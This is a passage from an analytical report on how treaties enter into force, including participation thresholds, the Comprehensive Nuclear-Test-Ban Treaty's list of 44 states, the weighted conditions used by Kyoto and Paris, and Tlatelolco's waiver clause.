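McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of inequality. A member of a three-player coalition earns 13.5, which is 10 less than each outsider, and someone who minds that gap enough would rather everybody earned 10. The same dislike would explain why groups chose a threshold of six in 31 rounds when three contributions were enough. Members earned 13.5 under either threshold, so the higher one only stopped others from earning more. The experimenters inferred this motive from the players' choices and did not measure it separately, but payoffs alone cannot explain why players gave up 3.5.

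If governments react in the same way, the threshold of nine in the ten-state example is riskier than it looks. A parliament might reject a treaty worth 5.5 to its country because the state that refused to join would get 9.

### States that differ

Real states differ, and they bargain over the threshold itself. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, found that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power may obtain a rule that lets it free ride. In the ten-state example, a state that could insist on a threshold of nine and be sure of being the one left out would get 9 instead of 6.5. Differences in cost alone may matter less. Li, Fujita and Zhang (2024) found that these differences have little effect on the number of members, though they affect the relative gains from an agreement.

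Negotiators' preferences seem to follow their countries' positions. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) reports a worldwide survey of delegates to climate talks. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour high membership requirements, while those from industrialised countries preferred a small club of large emitters. Each group may have preferred the rule that gave its own ratification more weight.

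### Where arms treaties depart from the models

Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their threshold requires. This is hard to explain if every state would rather free ride. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, had 22 more parties than it needed on the day it took effect. Barrett suggests that in most treaties the threshold may serve to coordinate states rather than to deter free riders.

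*Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) describes one such situation as a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation benefits the players only if enough of them take part. In a two-country version, suppose that each country gives up 6 by acting, and that each receives 10 if both act but nothing if only one does. Each gains 4 if both act, but a country that acts alone loses 6. Both acting is a stable outcome, but so is neither acting, and a country should act only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do so. A treaty that binds neither country until both have ratified removes the risk of losing 6, so even a distrustful government can safely ratify.

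Arms control often resembles a stag hunt more than it resembles pollution, because a state may be glad to disarm if its rival does and afraid to disarm first. But the stag hunt and the coalition models both assume that members keep their promises, and members in the laboratory had no chance to cheat. Barrett argues that this assumption does little harm, because a member that cheats can hurt the others no more than one that leaves, so a treaty that deters leaving can also deter cheating. That holds only if the others can see the cheating as they would see a withdrawal, and a state can hide weapons.

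Rivalry causes a deeper problem. Barrett's model covers only benefits that no country can be kept from enjoying, such as a healthy ozone layer, and each state's restraint helps all the others. But when one state gives up weapons, its rival may gain a military advantage as well as a share of any common benefit, which makes staying out more tempting. The rival's absence can also turn the members' gain into a loss. If an unrestrained outsider lowered each of the nine members' payoffs by 6, from 5.5 to −0.5, none of them would want a threshold of nine. The threat of collapse also won't sway a state that would rather have no treaty than accept limits. If the treaty can't take effect without that state, it can block the treaty by not joining.

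The ten states in the example are also interchangeable, so any nine are enough. But in an arms treaty, nine ratifications without the main rival's may matter less than two that include it.

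## What happens when a treaty names the states that must join?

Drafters who need a particular rival to join a treaty can make its entry into force depend on that state's ratification. Several important treaties had this kind of condition and still entered into force quickly. The UN Charter of June 1945 needed ratification by China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and by a majority of the other signatories. It took effect in under four months. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened for signature in October 1956, had a looser rule that required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two of those five could therefore have refused without blocking the statute, which entered into force in July 1957.

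The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, needed ratification only by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which had negotiated it. It took effect within three months of being signed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed ratification by the same three states, as depositaries, and by forty others. It took effect in March 1970.

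The states named in these treaties were mostly sponsors that wanted the treaty to work, so the condition mainly assured each of them that the others would accept the same obligations. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not name the states they expected to refuse. China and France stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. In *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban negotiations published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Rebecca Johnson argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably never have entered into force if it had required every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968 to join.

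The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 states that must join before it can take effect. When the negotiators wrote the list, one of those states had already announced that it would not join.

### Who wanted which formula

The test-ban talks began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. For two years, delegates paid little attention to entry into force, because in earlier negotiations that clause had been settled easily at the end.

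The eight states that mattered most included the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had stayed outside that treaty and either had nuclear weapons or could build them. Almost every other state had already promised not to acquire any. The table lists the main proposals recorded in UNIDIR's history, and its last column applies each proposal to the ratifications in place in October 2026.

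| Proposed by | Condition | Met in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Any 30 states | Yes |
| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 states | Yes |
| Sweden | 40 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states | No |
| United States | The five nuclear-weapon states, as a minimum | No |
| United States, as an alternative | 95 per cent of the states on a list | No (80 per cent of the final list) |
| Russia | 65 states, including all with nuclear reactors or research programmes | No |
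| Britain and France, at first | Every member of the Conference on Disarmament | No |
| China | Every member of the Conference and every state with nuclear reactors | No |
| India | A commitment by all parties to eliminate nuclear weapons within ten years | No |
| The chair, 28 May 1996 | 37 states hosting certain monitoring facilities | No |
| The chair, 20 June 1996 | The same 37 or, after five and a half years, any 75, unless a conference of ratifying states decided otherwise | Probably |
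| Final text | The 44 states in Annex 2 | No |

Most delegations preferred to require a simple number of ratifications, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, objected that this would not guarantee that any of the countries whose commitment was necessary would join. His first proposal resembled the default rule in the Vienna Convention. He argued that because the Conference worked by consensus, its members could all reasonably ratify a treaty they had accepted.

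In March 1996 Britain suggested naming only the states with no binding obligation to forgo nuclear weapons, which in practice meant the eight. Almost everyone disliked the idea. India and Israel complained that it singled them out. Japan and South Africa feared that it would legitimise three more nuclear powers. Egypt and other Arab states would not accept anything that seemed to recognise Israel's nuclear status. Some of the five also disliked sharing their special position.

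The negotiators therefore looked for a neutral description that would cover the eight without naming them as a group. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks in 1996, first tried a list of the 37 states that would host a main seismic station or a laboratory in the treaty's monitoring system. India responded on 26 June by withdrawing all its stations from the system. The British government had promoted the formula, but British scientists who had worked to persuade states to host stations regretted it.

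Two days later Ramaker replaced the 37 with the 44. The definition in Annex 2, which Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, reproduces in full, has three parts:

- The state belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, just after the Conference had grown from 38 members to 61.
- It formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session. This left out Yugoslavia, which could not participate during the Balkan wars, and Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to have a veto.
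- It appeared in the IAEA's list of states with research reactors (December 1995) or power reactors (April 1996).

The neutral wording brought in the eight states that mattered, but it also gave a veto to 36 others, including Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire. Three of today's nine holdouts, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are on the list only because they had reactors and seats at the Conference.

### India's objection

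In 1954 India called for an end to nuclear testing, but it came to see the 1996 draft treaty as a way of preserving other countries' advantage. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* gives India's two main complaints. The treaty allowed "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material without producing a nuclear yield and help established powers maintain their weapons. It also set no timetable for disarmament. India argued that a test ban alone would let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their tested arsenals while freezing everyone else's programmes.

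On 20 June Ambassador Arundhati Ghose told the Conference that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its existing form. She rejected any wording that would affect India's sovereign right to decide whether to join. In July she said that countries insisting on including India in the list "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

According to The Strategist, India had been willing to let others adopt a treaty that it would not join. UNIDIR's history describes the June speech as a warning that India would block consensus unless the entry-into-force clause became less specific. Both accounts suggest that India might not have blocked the treaty if its own ratification had not been required for the treaty to take effect.

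Weston expected the strict clause to bring India in. He reasoned that Pakistan could sign safely because the treaty would not bind it until India had ratified, and that India would then hate to be alone outside. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, predicted the opposite in a memo he circulated in early June. He argued that giving India the power to block entry into force would make the treaty an explosive issue in Indian politics, and that if India was unlikely to join, a clause requiring it to do so would be self-defeating. His prediction proved correct. Pakistan voted for the treaty in September but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean after India did.

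### Was the strict clause the price of a treaty?

Ramaker believed China and Russia would reject any draft that did not require all eight. Koplow quotes Ramaker's later judgement that the talks "could easily have broken down on this issue alone". The United States and others accepted the clause because they feared ending up with no treaty, and they hoped political pressure would eventually bring everyone in.

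Johnson doubts that the demand was so firm. China's chief negotiator said that inspections and "peaceful" nuclear explosions could prevent agreement on the treaty, but never said this about binding India, Israel and Pakistan. A former American official recalled a Russian memo proposing that the five conclude a treaty among themselves if the Conference missed its September deadline, and open it to others later. If the memo existed, Russia could have accepted a treaty that only the five had to ratify.

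The evidence about Britain is better. President Clinton and Prime Minister John Major discussed the clause at a summit in late June, and the British government then telephoned Weston with instructions to be more flexible. The call came too late. At a bad-tempered evening meeting on 26 June, the Mexican diplomat leading the discussion had already asked each delegation whether it could accept a strict list. Most seem to have thought the question was whether their governments had ordered them to oppose the list, and only India said it could not accept it. So a clause that most delegations disliked survived, partly because of exhaustion and bad timing.

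India then withheld its consent, and the talks ended in August without agreement. The UN General Assembly instead adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). It opened for signature two weeks later.

### What Article XIV requires

Under the first paragraph of Article XIV, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar waiting period and two-year minimum, but any 65 states could bring it into force. Under the test ban treaty, ratifications by other states cannot substitute for those of the states in Annex 2.

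Under the second paragraph, if the condition remained unmet after three years, the states that had ratified could hold a conference on "measures" to speed up ratification. India feared that this word might mean sanctions, so Ramaker stated for the record that it did not. The conference cannot waive the list either. States held the fourteenth conference in September 2025, and *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reports El Salvador's complaint that delegates were speaking to a practically empty room.

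### The nine holdouts

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the CTBT in July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing on 9 October. *History of the Treaty*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the nine states as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Nine were also missing in 2009, according to CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. The number fell to eight when Indonesia ratified in 2012 and returned to nine when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

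**The United States** was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but on 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which needed a two-thirds majority. According to ADST (2016), an oral-history project on American diplomacy, the Senate had not defeated a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles. President Obama promised to seek ratification again but never had enough votes. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" after accusing Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny.

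**China** signed the treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. During the talks, its ambassador said that China would stop testing once the treaty was in force, which worried delegates who expected a long wait. But China held its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium starting the next day. Some observers quoted by Koplow expect China to ratify soon after the United States does.

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023. Its stated reason was the American failure to ratify, according to GKToday's *Comprehensive NuclearTestBan Treaty*, an entry on an Indian reference site. Russia remains a signatory. Had the treaty been in force, Russia would have had to withdraw from it formally, a much more conspicuous step. A long list of required states therefore carries a second risk, that states which ratified early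 can revoke their ratification before the last ones join.

Neither India nor Pakistan has signed the treaty, and both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. India objects to the treaty itself. Pakistan offered India a binding bilateral test ban in 2016, which suggests that it objects to being bound when India is not.

**North Korea** has not signed, and it is the only state to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. In 1996 the negotiators had no special reason to fear that it would block the treaty, because it still belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later left that treaty and held its first nuclear test in 2006. Entry into force depends on how 44 governments behave over decades, which the negotiators could not foresee.

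**Egypt, Israel and Iran** have all signed. Egypt links its ratification to every state joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in its region means Israel, and to disarmament by the nuclear powers. Israel wants more monitoring stations working in the Middle East and says its decision will depend on the regional situation. In September 2025, Israel accused Iran of obstructing preparations for the treaty. Iran replied that Israel's warheads were the greatest obstacle to a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

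### The arithmetic of a long list

A long list can easily fail even when nearly every state on it is willing. Suppose that each of the 44 states will ratify with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all of them will is 0.98 multiplied by itself 44 times:

0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent.

If each listed state has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them ratify is 10 per cent. Each state would need a 98.4 per cent chance of ratifying to give the treaty an even chance. A list of three sponsors is far safer, because if each has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all three do is 86 per cent.

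Requiring slightly fewer than all the named states to ratify makes entry into force much more likely. Under the American suggestion of 95 per cent, 42 of the 44 states would be enough. The chance of at least 42 ratifying is 94 per cent if each state ratifies with probability 0.98, and 62 per cent if that probability is 0.95.

Governments do not decide independently, though. If one ratification leads to others, the chance that all will ratify is higher than these figures. In the extreme case where 43 states would copy one leader, and that leader had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the treaty's chance would also be 95 per cent instead of 10. For years, campaigners hoped that the United States would be such a leader. Giovannini (2021), in *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond*, calls this belief rational but untested, and now finds it far too simple in a time of great-power competition. Koplow similarly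 thinks that American ratification might bring in China and perhaps Israel, but that India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea would need much larger political changes.

When states make their ratification depend on another state's, one refusal can also block several ratifications. Pakistan is waiting for India, so India's decision to stay out leaves the treaty two ratifications short. Russia's withdrawal shows that one state's refusal can even lead another to revoke its ratification.

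In theory, Article XIV should remove the fear of going first, as the threshold of ten did in the ten-state example. The number of remaining holdouts suggests that most are not simply waiting for reassurance. India dislikes the terms, and North Korea wants to keep its weapons. Egypt wants concessions on other matters, and its ratification is useful leverage because the treaty cannot take effect without it.

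### A guarantee for rivals or a veto for opponents?

The case for the clause is the reasonable fear that a test ban could freeze a country's weapons at their present level while a rival remained free to improve its own. When the clause was being negotiated, the Chemical Weapons Convention was close to the 65 ratifications it needed to take effect, without either Russia or the United States. The test-ban negotiators wanted to avoid such a start. They succeeded only in the narrow sense that no nuclear power is bound while its rivals are free, because the treaty has not taken effect and binds nobody.

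States could have protected themselves with less harm to everyone else. Any government worried about a rival could have delayed its own ratification until the rival ratified, or ratified on the condition that the treaty would bind it only when a named state had joined. The treaty could then have taken effect among the states willing to join. Delegates discussed such conditions on ratification in 1996 but never formally proposed them.

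Critics are also right that the clause gave a known opponent a veto. Johnson concludes that it reassured only the treaty's opponents. Koplow names China, Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt as the core of the group that insisted on a strict list, but of these five only Britain has a ratification in place today.

But a shorter list would probably not have brought the treaty into force. As the table of proposals shows, even Sweden's moderate formula, which named only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, would be unmet. Apart from the chair's complicated plan of 20 June, the only proposals that would have been met were those that simply required a set number of states to join. Governments might have acted differently under another rule, however. Russia, for instance, might not have left a treaty that was already in force.

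A test ban that took effect after a set number of ratifications, from any states, would probably have lacked several nuclear powers at first, which would have limited its benefits. The Arms Control Association points out that short-notice inspections can't happen until the treaty enters into force, so nobody can settle the American allegation that China held a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. The available seismic data are inconclusive. But if the treaty were in force without China, inspectors would still have no right to visit Lop Nur.

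The advantage of an early start therefore depends on whether it would later have drawn in the nuclear powers. The treaty contains some of the incentives that worked for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its text, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), reserves the 51 seats on its Executive Council for parties and allows only their citizens to serve as inspectors. But the test ban cannot start without the states on its list, so none of them can miss out on these places by joining late, and they have little to lose by waiting. The test ban also has no trade restrictions, so even a fixed date would have put less pressure on the US Senate than the convention's date did in 1997.

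Nuclear testing has nearly stopped anyway. More than 2,000 nuclear explosions have taken place since 1945, but fewer than twelve of them in the past thirty years, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Supporters credit the treaty, and the monitoring system that its preparatory commission already runs has made secret tests easier to detect. The treaty cannot be the only cause, because Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing by 1992, before negotiations began. But the record shows that the entry-into-force clause has done less damage than its legal effect suggests. The treaty's supporters still lack a binding commitment that would make it harder for a government to resume testing, and American and Russian threats to do so have made that commitment more important.

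### The lesson for a fissile material treaty

The same problem would arise in a treaty banning the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. The United States proposed a much shorter list in its draft treaty of May 2006. The treaty would have entered into force once the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had ratified it. India, Israel and Pakistan could not have blocked it, but it could also have taken effect without them as members.

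*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), an article that shares its title with her book, drew lessons from the test ban for negotiators, who then seemed close to starting work on such a treaty. Johnson proposed that they treat legal and institutional questions, including entry into force, as a core issue alongside the treaty's scope, definitions and verification. She warned that clauses which look standard enough to copy from another treaty may turn out to be highly political.

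Negotiators have not had a chance to apply that advice, because the Conference on Disarmament needs consensus even to begin negotiations and Pakistan has blocked them since 2009. If talks begin, a condition that names only the five would leave out India and Pakistan, which outside experts believe are still producing fissile material for weapons. Naming those two as well would let either one keep the treaty from taking effect.

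## Can a treaty require a share of the activity instead of a list of states?

A treaty can take effect once any group of states with a large enough combined share of the activity has joined. This weighted condition lets drafters take account of a reluctant state without naming it. The best-known examples, in environmental and shipping treaties, also require a minimum number of states, so that a few large ones cannot bring the treaty into force alone.

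| Treaty | States needed | Further condition | Data used | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | Two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals | 1986 estimates | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 22 | 17 of them with a working reactor | Position when they ratify | June 1994 | October 1996 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 | 55% of industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions | 1990 | December 1997 | February 2005 |
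| Hong Kong Convention | 15 | 40% of world shipping tonnage, and enough capacity to recycle ships | Current figures | May 2009 | June 2025 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | Latest reports at December 2015 | December 2015 | November 2016 |

### The Montreal Protocol's 1986 figures

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under its entry-into-force clause, in UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after both conditions were met. They were met in time, according to a treaty-series note reproduced by Qanoon, a legal database in Oman.

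The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports (FCDO, 1990), so a chemical made in one country and used in another added to the weight of the country that used it. Counting production instead would have given exporters more weight.

Governments needed the 1986 figures anyway, because that year was also the baseline for the first limit on consumption. The year had ended before negotiators adopted the text, so no state could gain weight by using more. A government could still have won both a looser limit and a larger weight by overstating its 1986 consumption.

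### The Kyoto sum

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for industrialised countries, and only their emissions counted towards its second condition for taking effect. The UNFCCC, the UN body that runs the climate talks, fixed each country's share in a table. The United States had the largest share, at 36.1 per cent, followed by Russia with 17.4, Japan with 8.5 and Germany with 7.4.

The required number of states was easy to reach. According to the dates in the United Nations record, Iceland supplied the 55th ratification in May 2002. But only three of those 55 states, Iceland, the Czech Republic and Romania, appeared in the emissions table, and together they had 2.5 per cent of the total. Eight days later the fifteen members of the European Union ratified together and added 24.2 per cent.

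The United States had signed in 1998, but the Bush administration rejected the protocol in 2001. That left the following sum:

- Without the United States: 100 − 36.1 = 63.9 per cent.
- Without Russia as well: 63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5 per cent.

The protocol needed 55 per cent, and the remaining states together exceeded that by only 8.9 percentage points. Japan's 8.5 was just within that margin, so Russia was the only state whose refusal alone would have kept the protocol from taking effect. The American decision had made Russia pivotal, in the sense used in the ten-state example, although the text never mentioned Russia.

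The margin was even smaller in practice, because Australia, with 2.1 per cent, did not ratify until December 2007. With Australia outside too, Japan or Germany could also have blocked the protocol, but both had ratified by June 2002. By the end of that year, states with 44 per cent of the emissions had joined, but the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it almost two years later.

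### What Russia gained by waiting

Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, argue that the American withdrawal gave Russia a strong bargaining position, which President Putin used to seek rewards on other issues. Russia won the first large concession, on forests, in November 2001. The protocol let countries count some of the carbon their forests absorb towards their targets. Talks in Bonn earlier that year had allowed Russia 17 million tonnes of carbon a year, and the environmental news service edie reported that Russia got this raised to 33 million at the next conference. The European Union had offered 24.85 million, which negotiators expected Russia to accept, but according to the journalist Lyman, Russia got its full demand in the final hours. The larger forest credit weakened the protocol because it left Russia with more emission allowances to use or sell.

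In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reports that the EU also dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels. Russia promised only to raise the gas price for its industry from about $28 per thousand cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by 2010, when Western European countries were already paying $110 for Russian gas. Russia also kept Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports. Physics Today's *Russia to ratify climate protocol* reports that the EU had also hinted at visa-free travel for Russians.

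Putin denied a formal bargain but made little effort to hide the link between ratification and the WTO talks. "The EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO", he said, as quoted in DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004), and he promised to speed up ratification. The Duma approved the protocol by 334 votes to 73 on 22 October 2004, according to PBS NewsHour's *Russian Duma Approves Kyoto Protocol* (2004). Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later.

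Some of this might have happened anyway. The EU was Russia's main trading partner and had been negotiating with it over the WTO for six years. Russia's delay also had domestic causes. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that the limits would stifle growth, although most economists disagreed because Russian emissions had fallen by about 30 per cent since 1990.

The American withdrawal also reduced what Russia could expect to earn from selling spare allowances, because it removed the largest likely buyer. In 2001, estimates of those earnings ran from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. By 2004, one estimate was $150 million to $2 billion. Russia may have wanted concessions elsewhere partly because the protocol now offered it less.

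Still, the timing favours Henry and Sundstrom's view that trade and Russia's international image decided whether it ratified. The Russian prime minister announced in September 2002 that Russia would ratify, but the government waited until the EU had made concessions on Russia's entry to the WTO.

### Why the Paris Agreement started so soon

The Paris Agreement kept Kyoto's thresholds of 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, but counted the greenhouse gas emissions of the whole world. In the UNFCCC table drawn up for the agreement, China had 20.1 per cent, the United States 17.9 and Russia 7.5. If China and the United States had both refused to join, the other countries would still have had 62 per cent, enough to meet the emissions threshold. If Russia had also refused, the remaining share would have been 54.5 per cent, and the agreement could not have taken effect.

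None of the three delayed the Paris Agreement. Thirty-one governments joined on 21 September 2016, taking the number of parties past 55, according to UN climate chief Espinosa (2016), *Paris Agreement Sails Past Another Milestone En Route to Early Entry into Force*. The emissions condition was met on 5 October, according to the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016), and the agreement took effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption. In April, the secretariat's lawyers had considered scenarios only for 2017 and 2018, in UNFCCC's *Entry into force of the Paris Agreement*. They worried that a quick start would leave important decisions to a small group of early members, and suggested opening the first meeting and then suspending it until more states had joined.

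The formula is only part of the explanation. Each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, so joining demands less of a reluctant government than it did under Kyoto. The amendment that extended Kyoto's limits from 2013 to 2020 also suggests that the formula isn't the only factor. It had no weighted condition, so no single large emitter could hold it up, but it needed 144 ratifications. Brumme and Rübbelke note that it reached that number only in October 2020 and took effect a few hours before the period it covered ended.

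Counting world emissions would also have worked badly for Kyoto. China and India ratified the protocol in August 2002, and counting their emissions would have helped bring it into force sooner, but it set no limits for either of them. The condition could then have been met largely by states that had promised no cuts, while states with limits still had no assurance that their competitors would join.

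### Ships, scrapyards and reactors

The Hong Kong Convention sets safety and environmental rules for breaking up old ships. To take effect, it needed shipping states and the countries that recycle the ships, much as the cocoa agreement needed exporters and importers. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force*, a notice by the UN's shipping agency, lists three conditions: fifteen states, 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, and recycling capacity equal to at least 3 per cent of those states' tonnage.

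A ship's tonnage counts toward the country whose flag it flies, wherever its owner lives. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands therefore count for more in shipping treaties than other countries of their size.

A large flag state that joins without any recycling yards helps to meet the fleet condition but can make the recycling condition harder to meet, because the required recycling capacity rises with the ratifying states' share of the world fleet. When that share is 40 per cent, their yards need a capacity of 1.2 per cent of world tonnage. When Bangladesh and Liberia joined on 26 June 2023, the total reached 22 states and about 45.81 per cent of the fleet, according to *Entry Into force of IMO Hong Kong ship recycling Convention*, a notice by Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. The yards then needed a capacity of nearly 1.4 per cent. The few countries with large recycling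 industries had a lot of influence over when the convention took effect, although the text named none of them.

States took fourteen years to meet the conditions, and a two-year waiting period followed. Meanwhile, the European Union adopted its own rules in 2013, according to Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention*. Several recycling countries also applied the convention's technical standards voluntarily, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*. These early efforts reduced the harm from the delay, but they may also have made ratification seem less urgent. The 2004 convention on ships' ballast water, which needed 30 states with 35 per cent of world tonnage, took effect only in 2017.

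The Convention on Nuclear Safety used a simpler rule. It required 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had sustained a chain reaction. The United States, with more than a hundred reactors, counted the same as Slovenia, with one, so nobody had to measure anything beyond whether a state had such a reactor. Any 17 of the roughly thirty states with nuclear power could meet the reactor requirement, so no single state could block the convention, and it took effect in a little over two years. The test-ban treaty's list was also based partly on reactors, but every state on it must ratify. The weakness of the nuclear safety rule is that all 17 could have been small operators.

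### Whose figures, and from which year?

Kyoto's table covered only the 34 industrialised parties that had reported their emissions by 11 December 1997. Ukraine had not, so its ratification in April 2004 added nothing to the ratifying states' share, although a Danish Environmental Protection Agency table puts its 1990 emissions at about 672 million tonnes, more than Britain's. Even if Ukraine had been included, the protocol would still have depended on Russia, because the ratifying states would have had only about 47 per cent.

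The Paris table uses 2013 emissions for the United States, 2005 emissions for China and 2000 emissions for India, and the UNFCCC warns that the total is not an accurate estimate of world emissions. The table also lists higher emissions for Sierra Leone than for Spain, which is almost certainly a mistake. But every government could see in advance what each ratification would add, and nobody could reopen the figures when the total came close to 55 per cent. That certainty is probably more important than accuracy for a legal trigger.

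But a fixed base year goes out of date. The 38 developed countries with Kyoto limits produced 62 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide when states drafted the climate convention, according to *CO2 emissions booming, shifting east* (2008). Their share was 57 per cent in 1997 and 49.7 per cent when the protocol took effect. By then, 55 per cent of the group's emissions was little more than a quarter of the world's.

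Updating the weights would have let more countries block the protocol. By the end of the 1990s, American emissions were about 13 per cent above their 1990 level, while Russia's were about 30 per cent below. If the other countries' emissions had stayed the same, new weights would have given the United States about 41 per cent and Russia about 12. After the American refusal, the remaining countries would have had only four points more than required, so Russia, Japan and Germany could each have blocked the protocol.

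Shipping conventions use shares that can fall as well as rise. If states with 40.5 per cent of world tonnage had ratified, and owners then moved ships making up 1 per cent of world tonnage to the flags of states that had not, the ratifying states' share would fall back below 40 per cent even though no government had changed its position.

### When a share becomes a veto

If a treaty requires states with 55 per cent of the activity to join, any group with more than 45 per cent can block it. Under Montreal's two-thirds rule, a group needed slightly more than a third. No single country had 45 per cent of the emissions in Kyoto's table, so none had a veto in 1997. Russia gained one only when the United States withdrew.

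Drafters can check for this problem beforehand by assuming that the state most likely to refuse stays out, then seeing whether any other state could block the treaty alone. Kyoto's condition fails this test if the United States stays out, while the Paris condition passes whichever single state stays out.

A lower share reduces the risk. If Kyoto had required 44 per cent, New Zealand's ratification in December 2002 would have met the condition, and the protocol would have taken effect in March 2003 without Russia. But its members would have taken on limits while the two largest emitters in the group had none. States may accept that for pollution, where restraint by some still helps, but military rivals would find it much harder to accept.

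Where a few states dominate an activity, as they may with AI computing power, the required share can decide whether each of them has a veto. Suppose two rivals have 40 per cent each and all other states together have 20. If the treaty requires more than 60 per cent, each rival has a veto, just as if the treaty had named them both. At 60 per cent or below, the treaty can take effect with only one of them bound by it.

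## How can a treaty blocked by its own conditions be rescued?

The states that chose the test-ban treaty's entry-into-force condition cannot simply amend it. Most of a treaty normally has no legal effect until the treaty enters into force. The clauses on joining and on entry into force apply earlier, but Koplow points out that the amendment clause does not. All 44 listed states would therefore have to ratify the treaty before anyone could use that clause to remove the requirement that they all ratify. Even then, a single party could block any amendment by voting against it.

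States can still make a further treaty about the first one, but it binds only the states that accept it, so changing the terms for everyone requires everyone's consent. Latin American states avoided this problem in 1967 by including a way around it in their treaty, and a much larger group found a way around it for the law of the sea in 1994.

### Tlatelolco's optional conditions

The Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. It opened for signature in February 1967, with conditions for entry into force as demanding as the test ban's. Every state in the region had to ratify the treaty. Outside powers with territories there, and all states with nuclear weapons, had to ratify separate protocols. Members also had to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

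But Article 28, in the text published by the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, let each signatory waive any or all of these conditions for itself. The treaty would then bind that state as soon as it deposited a declaration of the waiver. The waiver was a compromise between Brazilian and Mexican negotiators, who disagreed about how strict the conditions should be.

The treaty took effect on 22 April 1968, when El Salvador joined Mexico in ratifying it and waived the conditions, according to Military Wiki. *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* reports that it was in force for about three quarters of the eligible states within eight years, and for 23 of them by January 1989. Of the four important states still missing, Cuba had not signed, Argentina had not ratified, and Brazil and Chile had ratified without using the waiver, so they could support the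 treaty without being bound by it. Argentina, Brazil and Chile accepted it in 1994. Cuba was the last state to ratify, on 23 October 2002, according to NTI.

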